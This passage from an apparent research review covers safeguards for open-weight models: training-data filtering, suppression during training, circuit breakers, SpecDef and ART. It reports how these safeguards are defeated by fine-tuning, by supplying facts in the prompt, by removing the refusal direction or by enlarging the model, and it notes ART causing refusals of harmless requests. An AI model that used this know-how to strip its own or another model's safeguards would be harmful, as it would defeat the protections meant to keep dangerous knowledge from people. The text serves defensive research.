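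That obstacle is smaller where the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions about non-viral proteins as much with the filter as without it, but on viral proteins the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a barrier for much larger models.

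Developers can also train against a subject while the model is still learning everything else. In a method from November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of them for gradient ascent, with one backward step after every 50 ordinary ones. They measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

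| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of training needed to recover the targeted knowledge by about 20, while unlearning after training increased it by only half. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did, though it had little effect on general text. The protection is still small, because the 2.09 million tokens needed are about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

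The figures for filtering alone are thousands of times lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure an easier task. A model can probably get better at predicting medical writing by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it learns enough facts to answer questions.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, a method that works better as models grow. But they warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples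 in its prompt, or from the few that slip past the filter.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. A company that hosts its own filtered model could even use this weakness by giving the model access to a restricted library only for trusted users.

Circuit breaking helps where filtering is weak because it acts on the activations that harmful text produces, which arise even when the prompt supplies the facts. Filtered models with circuit breakers failed most of the questions even when the prompt included the summary. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples, and withstood direct changes to activations better than filtering alone. It may also have made fine-tuning slightly harder.

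None of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt. If fine-tuning weakens the circuit breaker and the prompt supplies the missing facts, neither defence offers much protection.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had another language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the last stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the false papers still made them more familiar with the subject.

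### Making the weights harder to change

Since the same model can take forms that learn at different speeds, a developer could release it in a very slow one. Rosati and colleagues do this with a method called SpecDef, which has a mathematical basis. Training moves each weight by the slope of the loss times a step size, and where the loss curves sharply the steps have to be small. Take the loss 50w², which has a slope of 100w. A step size of 0.03 changes w to

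w − 0.03 · 100w = −2w

so w doubles in size at every step and training blows up. SpecDef changes the weights in a way that keeps the model's outputs the same but makes the loss curve far more sharply. The attacker then has to choose between steps so small that they do almost nothing and steps that wreck the model.

With the defence at a high enough setting, every attempt to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP-Bio material damaged the model's language before it could relearn the subject. The defence left the model's ordinary abilities almost unchanged before fine-tuning. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

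Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands their defence, or any of a broad class of similar ones, can restore fast training by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. They recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse and say that security against a determined attacker will need something other than slower training.

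Users can also alter a downloaded model in ways other than fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against other simple interventions. They propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), another defence of the refusal direction. During training, ART repeatedly simulates removing that direction and adjusts the weights so that the edited model gets worse at producing harmful answers. It also trains the unedited model to keep refusing.

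They tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B, alone and together with TAR, an earlier method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks:

| Safeguard | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after removal of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone made no difference against fine-tuning attacks, which it doesn't simulate. The combination did best overall, but removing the refusal direction still defeated it two times out of three. On a small Gemma model, adding ART raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but it lowered them from 13.5% to 5% in a version that already had TAR. Kuo and colleagues think robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself, because training a model only to refuse leaves it available to anyone who gets past the refusal.
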